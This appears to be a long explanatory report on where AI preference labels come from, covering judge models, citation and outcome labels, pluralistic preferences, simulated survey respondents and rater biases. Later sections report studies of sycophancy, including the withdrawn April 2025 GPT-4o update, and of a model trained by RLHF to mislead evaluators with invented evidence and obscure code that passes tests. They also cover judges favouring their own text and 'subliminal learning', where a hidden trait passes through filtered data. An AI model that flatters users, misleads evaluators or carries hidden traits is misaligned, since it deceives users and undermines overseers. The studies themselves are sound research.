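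The choice of judge also mattered. On overall usefulness, the Qwen judge's ranking of the ten contestants (nine AI systems and the human writers) had a correlation of 0.47 with the experts' ranking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.81 with the same basic approach. When the researchers added a few comparisons that experts had already judged, and research gaps taken from human-written reviews, Qwen rose to 0.79 and Claude to 0.98, so a small amount of human data corrected most of the error in the rankings. But a judge can rank ten contestants well and still get many individual pairs wrong, and training on preference labels uses the individual pairs.

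### Eight majorities out of ten

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for a model judge in *The Alien Space of Science*. AI agents carried out research ideas and wrote up the results, and GPT-5.5 compared the reports. To check its judgments, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

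Ten pairs provide very little evidence. A judge choosing at random would match the majority on at least eight of them about 5% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true agreement rate from 44% to 97%.

The gap between 68% and 58% is also less impressive than it looks. Suppose that 70% of experts favour the more popular report in every pair. Two random experts will then agree 58% of the time, by the same formula as before. A judge that always picks the more popular report will agree with a random expert 70% of the time, even if its judgement is no better than theirs, because it never takes the minority side. The experts also read finished reports with results in them, so the check provides little evidence about judging an idea that nobody has tried.

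### Citations and results in place of labels

A developer can also use real outcomes as labels. They take two past ideas, find out which one did better, and train a model to predict that result from what people knew at the start.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, did this with citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. A model read the titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose a paper, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing the one with more citations. In testing, an answer counted only if the model gave it in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model:

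| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without this training, so a much larger model may already have most of the ability gained by training on citations. The improvement on review scores is the most interesting result, because the model was trained only on citations. The model also improved by at least eight points on pairs of papers by the same academic, so recognising famous names cannot fully explain its improvement.

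Tong and colleagues next used a smaller version of this judge as the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas, but other models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from the same judge before it had learned from citations, so the citations account for only a modest part of the gain.

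Experimental results are a cleaner label than citations. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers to predict which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs when given a tool for finding related papers. OpenAI's o3, which had no such training, did no better than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and beat 25 human experts by a large margin. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

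In Coyne's terms, these labels are evidence about a fact. The experiment gives better evidence than an expert's guess, so paying experts to predict the winners would have produced worse training data.

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model sees what happened after a proposal, works out why a judge model misjudged it, and rewrites the judge's rules and notes. The judge sees only the proposal. In one small test, letting the teacher see later evidence raised the judge's accuracy from 53% to 67%. However, the answers counted as correct came from other models with access to the same later evidence, so the test shows that a judge can learn from hindsight but not that it learned what scientists value.

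### What outcomes leave out

Citations measure attention as well as merit. *TastyBench* found that leading models were poor at predicting how fast papers gather citations, but it also suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of taste. Tong and colleagues point out that some important papers attract few citations for years. A model trained on early counts would learn to underrate such papers.

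An idea that nobody tried has no outcome, so training pairs taken from published papers contain few of the choices that matter most to a researcher, between a promising idea and one that would have wasted a year. They also favour whatever a field was already doing. Artiles and colleagues ranked 1.14 million three-way combinations of existing research ideas, using scoring models trained only on papers from before 2025. Their top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, when chance would have produced 21. The models did much less well on the 1,411 of the 2,424 that combined ideas never before found together in one paper. The top 10,000 included only 29 of these, when chance would have produced 12.

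*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses what a field later published as the standard. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature that ended in 2025, and the researchers compared these with papers from 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know where the proposals came from rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected success, and the ideas that no human paper shared fared worst. This suggests that the models' different approaches were not good ideas that people had missed.

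Those experts were predicting success, which people also do badly. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an earlier study in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared. An expert's label on an untested idea is therefore a poor substitute for the result of testing it.

In Kanke's study, six models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. The models predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, then ranked their proposals. To avoid missing outcomes, Kanke had other agents attempt all 415, including those ranked last. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first.

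Even complete results still needed judgement. Four of the agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three had set the threshold at five percentage points and passed. The fourth had set it at eight and failed, but all three reviewers read its result as support for the same conclusion. Kanke also used three models to decide which findings were worth having, and the models may have been too generous. Kanke cites Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who tested 12 models on 1,099 real research proposals, as evidence that models lean strongly towards approval when asked whether a proposal is sound.

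Researchers can also want different things from the same evidence. Fan and colleagues asked seven quantum-algorithm researchers to choose between proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. Learning from 15 choices per person raised the accuracy of predictions from 68.0% to 69.3%, which is about one more correct answer on 70 test comparisons. Two researchers may both predict the outcome correctly and still disagree about which project to fund if one values a new concept and the other a method that works in many settings.

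## Can a model stand in for people who disagree?

Those two researchers disagreed about what is worth having, so no experiment could have proved either of them wrong. Ordinary requests produce the same kind of disagreement. Suppose 100 people read two sound answers about how to start exercising at home, and 60 prefer the detailed one while 40 prefer the short one. A developer who keeps only the majority view records that the detailed answer is better. A judge model that assigns a 99% probability to the detailed answer being better then scores almost perfectly against that record, although 40 of the 100 people preferred the short one.

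### What a majority label leaves out

A second judge that gives the detailed answer only 60% would also pick it, so both judges agree with the same 60 people and have the same accuracy. Their log loss, which is the measure used in training, differs. Averaged over the 100 people, it is 1.85 for the judge at 99% and 0.67 for the judge at 60%. A coin toss would score 0.69, so the judge at 99% predicts these people's choices less well than a coin toss does.

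Even with accurate labels, the trained model may not serve both groups. If 60 of 100 people prefer the more detailed of two answers, the correct score difference is ln(60/40), or 0.41. RLHF multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer over the other by e^(r/β), where r is the score difference and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the trained model would write the detailed one 60% of the time with β at 1, but 98% with β at 0.1, so the other 40 people would almost never get the answer they prefer.

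Whether a developer can do better than following the majority's choice depends on why people split. If everyone prefers a detailed answer to a short one on 60% of days, no fixed rule beats the majority's choice. If 60 people always want detail and 40 never do, a model that knew which kind of user it had could satisfy all 100. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated labels from the same people. Many datasets have too few labels per pair of answers to reveal the split. Three people drawn at random from a large population with a 60/40 split would be unanimous 28% of the time, and most of them would prefer the short answer 35% of the time.

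### Twenty-five raters for every answer

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough labels per item to show where people disagree. They took 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5 and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers, which made 31,250 labels in all. People often split almost evenly over which answer in a pair was better.

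The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four judge models and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was based on the probability each assigned to the answer. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less closely on answers of similar quality, and on answers that divided the raters. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because models train mostly on clear-cut cases.

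Some of the drop occurs simply because the ratings vary less. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings, and we keep only answers whose ratings vary half as much. The correlation falls to 0.35 even if the judge's errors are no larger than before. The main analysis also doesn't show how well half the raters would have predicted the other half on these answers, so we can't tell how far the models fell short of what was possible. The drop still matters in practice, because if a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, training will favour one of them for no good reason.

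Models can express doubt when the format allows it. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they became less certain as the three human annotators disagreed more. Some of the false certainty in preference labels may therefore come from forcing a choice between A and B. But a developer can't learn from "hard to say" which people prefer which answer.

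### What the re-evaluation challenges

The title *Artificial Hivemind* refers to a separate claim, that language models all give similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined that claim, partly with responses the original team had shared.

| Claim in *Artificial Hivemind* | What the re-evaluation found |
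|---|---|
| Metaphors about time from 25 models form two clusters, "a river" and "a weaver" | In responses from 43 of the original team's models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving, with many rarer images besides |
| Answers to the same request are unusually alike, often with a similarity above 0.8 | The original baseline was answers to unrelated requests. Answers to the same request that express different ideas still pass 0.8 in 20–32% of pairs, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests |
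| Developers need to change how they train models | Five simple rewordings of the request made the answers measurably more varied |
| Reward models and judges match people less well where people disagree | Not examined |

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore do not dispute the finding about judges. They also do not deny that models repeat themselves, since 90% for one metaphor is very concentrated. They argue that nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, because the original study collected none. They tried to collect a small set themselves but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

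### Same description, different priorities

Two judges may choose different answers because they see different qualities in them, or because they value the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations. The researchers had 21 judge models choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs, then compare the same answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail.

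Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. On one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner. All 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found answer A more insightful.

Cao and colleagues describe each judge's choice with the formula

P(A beats B) = σ(b + Σ wₖdₖ)

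where σ is the logistic function, dₖ records which answer has more of attribute k, wₖ is the weight the judge gives that attribute, and b is a constant. In a simple version, dₖ is 1 if A has more and −1 if B does, and b is zero. A judge that gives insight a weight of 1.0 and specificity 0.6 then has a total of 0.4 on the workout pair and picks A with a probability of 60%. With the two weights swapped, the probability is 40%.

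The 85.9% agreement figure overstates how alike the judges are. It excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison where a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most to the judges' choices: 66% for whether the final answer was correct and 64% for factual accuracy. A good deal of the disagreement is therefore ordinary error rather than a difference in priorities. The evidence about people is encouraging but very limited. On 21 hand-picked cases, seven raters agreed on 58% of overall choices and 93% of attributes.

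The researchers next kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from the labels in 17 existing datasets. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, the gains flattened after 128 to 256 labels. If this holds up, a group of users would only have to teach a judge how much specificity they want, not what "specific" means, and a few hundred labels might be enough. However, some of the datasets contain AI or benchmark labels, and using one set of weights per dataset treats priorities as the same for every request. The labels still have to come from the right people, because better perception "does not specify whose standards a judge should follow", in the paper's words.

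Pooling the votes of several model judges doesn't appear to reproduce people's standards. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. A majority vote of eight large models matched people's verdicts (A, B or a tie) only about half the time. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, did significantly better.

### When users state their own criteria

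*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,794 comparisons that users of the LMArena website had made on creative and everyday requests. Two annotators rechecked 50 of them and found both answers acceptable in more than 92%. Seven reward models scored between 59% and 84% on a benchmark that mostly tests correctness, but all averaged between 60% and 69% on these subjective comparisons.

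Those scores may be close to the best possible. Each pair is labelled by only one user, so even a judge that always picks the more popular answer will disagree with users in the minority. More labels of the same kind couldn't raise that limit, but information about the individual user could. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge matched the majority view of which argument was more persuasive 72% of the time. But on average only 65% of people held the majority view, so the judge would agree with a randomly chosen person roughly 57% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other (56%).

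Jia and colleagues then gave the judges criteria, which GPT-4o wrote by reading each pair of answers and describing what someone who preferred each one might want. Given the criteria for the answer the user actually chose, GPT-4.1 picked that answer about 95% of the time. Given the opposite criteria, it picked the matching answer about 89% of the time, so it still leaned towards the popular answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained for this task picked the matching answer about 97% of the time with either set of criteria.

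The experiment shows that a model can apply an unpopular preference once somebody has expressed it. It doesn't show that the small model can identify what users want, because GPT-4o derived the criteria from the same two answers the model had to choose between, and no user stated them. In a ranking of 12 chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 fell from first to last when the stated preference was for concise answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from last to first. For preferences such as length, one sentence from the user may be more useful than thousands of labels from other people.

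### Predicting people from who they are

Most users won't write down their criteria, so a developer might have a model guess them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with real answers from two large surveys, one of Americans' attitudes and one of values in 63 countries. Four models predicted a person's answer to a question from their age, sex, education and other characteristics. The study compared these predictions with those from a lookup table, which gives the most common answer among other respondents with the same characteristics.

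| Correct predictions | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best model result | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst model result | 49.6% | 17.0% |

The models did much better at predicting totals. When they gave a percentage for each possible answer, their totals for the US questions were close to the real ones. But a model can get the totals right and still be very wrong about groups. Suppose 60% of the population is conservative, and 60% of both conservatives and everyone else trust banks. A model that predicts that every conservative trusts banks and nobody else does gets the total exactly right, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points about conservatives and by 60 about everyone else.

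Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerated how closely people's characteristics predict their answers. They measured how much of the variation in answers a characteristic explains, from 0% if the two are unrelated to 100% if the characteristic determines the answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% and 60–69%. A developer who used the models to find which group held a view most strongly would have picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. Stereotyping was at least as strong in larger models as in the smallest. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which simulated averages were roughly right, but some links between people's characteristics and their answers ran in the wrong direction.

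Giving a model more information about each person improves its predictions only slightly. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with both the participants and these "digital twins" and compared the responses. The model's accuracy was 74.8% with all the answers, 74.6% with demographic facts alone and 73.4% with no personal information. Random responses scored 62.9%, because the measure gives credit for near misses. The correlation between the twins' responses and the participants' rose from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20 with all the answers, which is still weak.

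The twins' average response differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average from ten real people would be about as accurate. A developer who wants to know what a population thinks of something new would therefore do better to ask a few dozen people than to simulate thousands.

Models seem to predict people's answers better when those people have already answered similar questions. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used people's answers about retirement to build simulated respondents, which reproduced interactions between characteristics that were missing when only demographics were used. The researchers removed only the answer they wanted to predict, so the model could still see answers to closely related questions. A developer could use this method to extend a survey to related questions, but would still need people to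 answer the original survey.

### Collecting the disagreement

A preference label can record only a choice between the answers on offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, collecting more labels won't show this difference.

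Researchers surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose between model-generated replies hand-picked to express different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English replies of 21 models were nearly all secular and favoured self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four replies expressed traditional values, or none emphasised security.

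This also limits PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations about values between chatbots and a demographically balanced group of people. Standard training methods were poor at learning these differences from its responses because the responses were too alike. *PLURAL* (2026), another dataset of values from several countries, adds that PRISM is heavily skewed towards the West.

The remedy was to tell a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from the same five countries, in which more than 2,500 sets of replies have labels from at least ten people. Models wrote the replies and people chose between them, which seems a sensible division of the work.

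OpenAI has collected similar data to revise its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of several contested requests and explained their rankings. A model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

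The participants also rated and wrote criteria for good replies, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires relevant Islamic context and another rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

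On new replies, both versions predicted an individual's choice between two replies a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's combined ordering about 75% of the time, so dropping the conflicts didn't seem to reduce accuracy. But the score against the crowd's combined ordering would barely change if a minority's criteria had been lost, for the same reason that the two judges in the exercise example couldn't be told apart by their accuracy.

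### Should developers ask people anyway?

Simulated respondents are still too inaccurate to replace individuals. They may improve, but some people would still want to be asked, most obviously those who think a label carries authority because of who gave it. There are also practical reasons to ask people directly. A model that perfectly predicted people's quick choices would reproduce their lack of reflection. OpenAI notes that its participants judged each reply in isolation, and might have given their view on erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. People who are asked directly can discuss such trade-offs and change their minds. OpenAI also worries that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate because people find it hard to interpret, and acknowledges that it never showed participants the final changes it drew from their answers.

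Researchers can't ask everyone about everything. To rank 12 chatbots on the 522 requests in Jia and colleagues' benchmark, one user would have to make 6,264 comparisons with a baseline model, which would take more than 100 hours at a minute each. OpenAI tried having a researcher read participants' explanations and propose changes to the Model Spec. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. But OpenAI expects manual review to become unworkable as the number of participants grows.

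This reply is convincing about the number of questions but much less convincing about the number of people. A random sample of 1,000 can measure a 60-40 split to within about three percentage points, however large the population is. A group that makes up 5% of the population would contribute only about 50 people to that sample, with a margin of about 14 points, so a developer would need to recruit more of them. The developer could ask the sample about the most contested cases, have a model extend the answers to similar ones, and check the results with people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company as investing in this kind of public feedback.

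Even with a perfect measurement of a 60-40 split, developers would still have to decide what the model should do about it. OpenAI suggests that it might eventually offer several defaults that reflect different values. This would suit disagreements about length, tone or religious comfort, where one user's choice doesn't affect the others. It wouldn't work for something like targeted political persuasion, which affects people other than the user who asks for it. In such cases the developer has to choose one rule for everybody, and a large minority will dislike it.

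## What does each source of labels get wrong?

Most experiments on judge models count a judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with people. This is fair if human errors are random, as Lambert's rule suggests, because random errors lower every judge's score by a similar amount. But some human errors consistently lean in one direction, and a judge that avoids those errors scores worse than one that copies them.

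### Confident answers

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model answers from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less. An overall rating is therefore a rather weak signal of whether an answer is accurate.

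The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed many of the errors, and missed more in assertive answers. Cautious answers had fewer errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they had more.

Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this, because their general impression of a response affects their answer. When researchers included responses to a different request, raters marked them down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

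Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that raters reward confidence for its own sake, because better answers may sound more confident. A model can also sound less assertive without being rated lower, as Cohere's Command 52B did compared with Llama 2 at the same level of rated quality.

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers, but some of the length bias in trained models may come from the reward model instead. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's chat labels after reversing a share of them at random. Reversing half the labels leaves no information in them, but the reward models' scores still rose with answer length (a correlation of 0.39, up from 0.16 with the original labels).

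Accuracy on new pairs, the usual test of a reward model, shows little of the damage from wrong labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Which labels were wrong mattered more. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores removed nearly everything the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left most of it intact. A rater's preference for confident wording probably decides close pairs more often than clear ones, so it may do more harm than its frequency suggests.

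### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply crowdworkers chose in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's views, and used those features to predict the crowdworkers' choices. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, however, and more truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

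"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also used 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. Crowdworkers with no stake in the matter usually preferred a reply that explained the mistake to one that convincingly agreed with it, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2 also struggled with the hardest misconceptions, preferring the false reply to the explanation 45% of the time. When the true reply corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model preferred the false one 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. The test was severe because each false reply was the one that a similar reward model had rated highest out of 4,096 attempts.

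Agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a judge model record both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in their results is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less:

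| Human preference data | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed less | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat data | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, which weakens the claim that people generally teach models to flatter. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own messages. Community Alignment's annotators, who took part in a study of differing values, slightly preferred replies that pushed back against invalid moral or interpersonal claims, but they did not prefer pushback overall. The datasets also contain different conversations, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole contrast. Bhattacharjee and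 colleagues did not train models on these labels, so they can't say how much sycophancy training on each dataset would produce.

Users' ratings contributed to a well-known failure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

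The users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, so more ratings would not have revealed the sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests the company used to decide on the release measured it.

Newer models differ widely in how sycophantic they are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The share of replies that wrongly agreed ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Rates also depend heavily on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026)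 cites a 2025 study in which a simple statement of opinion led models from seven families to agree with false beliefs 64% of the time on average. The lowest rates suggest that training can nearly eliminate this kind of sycophancy, but nobody outside the companies knows which labels achieved it.

### Answers that the labeller can't check

If raters approve of whatever convinces them, training on their approval might make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. People had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In a second task, the model wrote programs, which people had ten minutes to check.

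| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model invented more plausible evidence about the stories. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests people wrote to check them.

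Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model received none of the story. The model being trained rarely had enough text to work out the right answer, and the reward model had no way to identify it, so training could reward little except persuasion.

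They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned before it answered, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two versions.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the original experiment still shows that a model can learn to mislead people. It no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect. A judge model that was not given the story would have the same fault as the human evaluators, because it too would have to reward persuasion. The remedy in either case is to give the labeller the evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less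 often.

### Cases that most people miss

People looking for something rare tend to overlook it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it has turned up in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied how it affects training labels.

They first reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote then makes matters worse. If each person finds a cancerous cell with probability p, a majority of three finds it with probability

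p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With a miss rate of 51.1% and independent errors, a majority of seven would miss 52.4%. The misses in the real data also rose as the researchers added votes.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a commercial platform for labelling medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixes in images with known answers to give people feedback and score them. The researchers varied how many of those images showed cancerous cells, and whether people gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

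Raising the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, at the cost of more false alarms. With the share left at 20%, correcting the probabilities afterwards worked better still. The correction turns a probability p into f(p) as follows:

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here α and β come from the images with known answers. For example, when the average of nine people's answers was between 29% and 43%, about 75% of the cells were cancerous. With α at 1 and β at 1.7, an average of 36% becomes 75%, which changes the cell's label from "healthy" to "cancerous".

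| Labels, with 20% of the feedback images cancerous | Cancerous cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% |
| Majority of nine, yes or no | 28% |
| Average of nine probabilities, each person's corrected separately | about 55% |
| The same, with the average corrected too | about 9% |

Voting helped here because the typical person found most of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person separately backfired, probably because each had seen too few images with known answers. Correcting the average worked because it pooled those answers, and false alarms rose only to about 3%. Image classifiers trained on the nine-person majority vote still missed 24% of the cancerous cells, so most of the human error carried over to the classifiers.

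Nobody has repeated this with preference labels. But workers who screen chatbot conversations for rare abuses face a similar task, and their employer could give them feedback by mixing in more conversations already known to contain abuse.

### Judges that prefer familiar text

Judge models favour text they wrote themselves, a bias with no close human counterpart. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time. Models fine-tuned to recognise their own writing better also preferred it more strongly.

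Judges' ability to recognise their own writing can't fully explain their bias, since the judges in the preference leakage experiments favoured models trained on their responses without reliably recognising those models' answers. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offers a simpler explanation. Judges give higher scores than people do to text that the judges can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A judge can easily predict its own writing and that of a model that learned from it.

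A judge may prefer its own answer because that answer really is better, so a developer can measure the bias only by comparing the judge's choices with an independent standard, such as careful human labels. Using different model families to write, label and score the data removes the strongest form of the bias. Running the same judge again doesn't reduce it, because the text will be just as familiar to the model.

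### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Synthetic data can carry a trait that neither people nor judges can detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

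This happened because the teacher and student started as the same model. The instruction to love owls slightly changed which numbers the teacher produced. A student that starts with the same weights can imitate those changes by moving its weights in roughly the direction that would also make it resemble the teacher in other ways. The researchers proved a version of this for a single small training step. When the two models had different starting weights, the trait generally did not pass on.

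Filtering is therefore a poor defence, and more data of the same kind would strengthen the trait. Developers can use a generator with a different base model from the one being trained, or test the generator thoroughly before it writes anything. The second option matters more because companies often use their own models to write training data for the next ones, as Anthropic does with Claude. Data that a model only labelled may carry less risk than the teacher-written text Cloud and colleagues used, because a preference label contains far less information than a page of text.

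### Loss of variety

The last fault builds up over several rounds of training, and researchers call the result model collapse. Suppose that one in 100 of a model's answers contains a dry joke, and that the next model learns from 100 of those answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains a joke. If so, the new model may never learn to make one, and neither may any model trained on its output. Real datasets are much larger, but they also contain many rare things, so some can still be lost this way.

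In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping 10% of the original articles in every round prevented most of the decline.

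Keeping all the earlier data also limits the error. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model (linear regression) in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). If each round's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value after the first round. ALMA, described earlier, accumulated its data this way.

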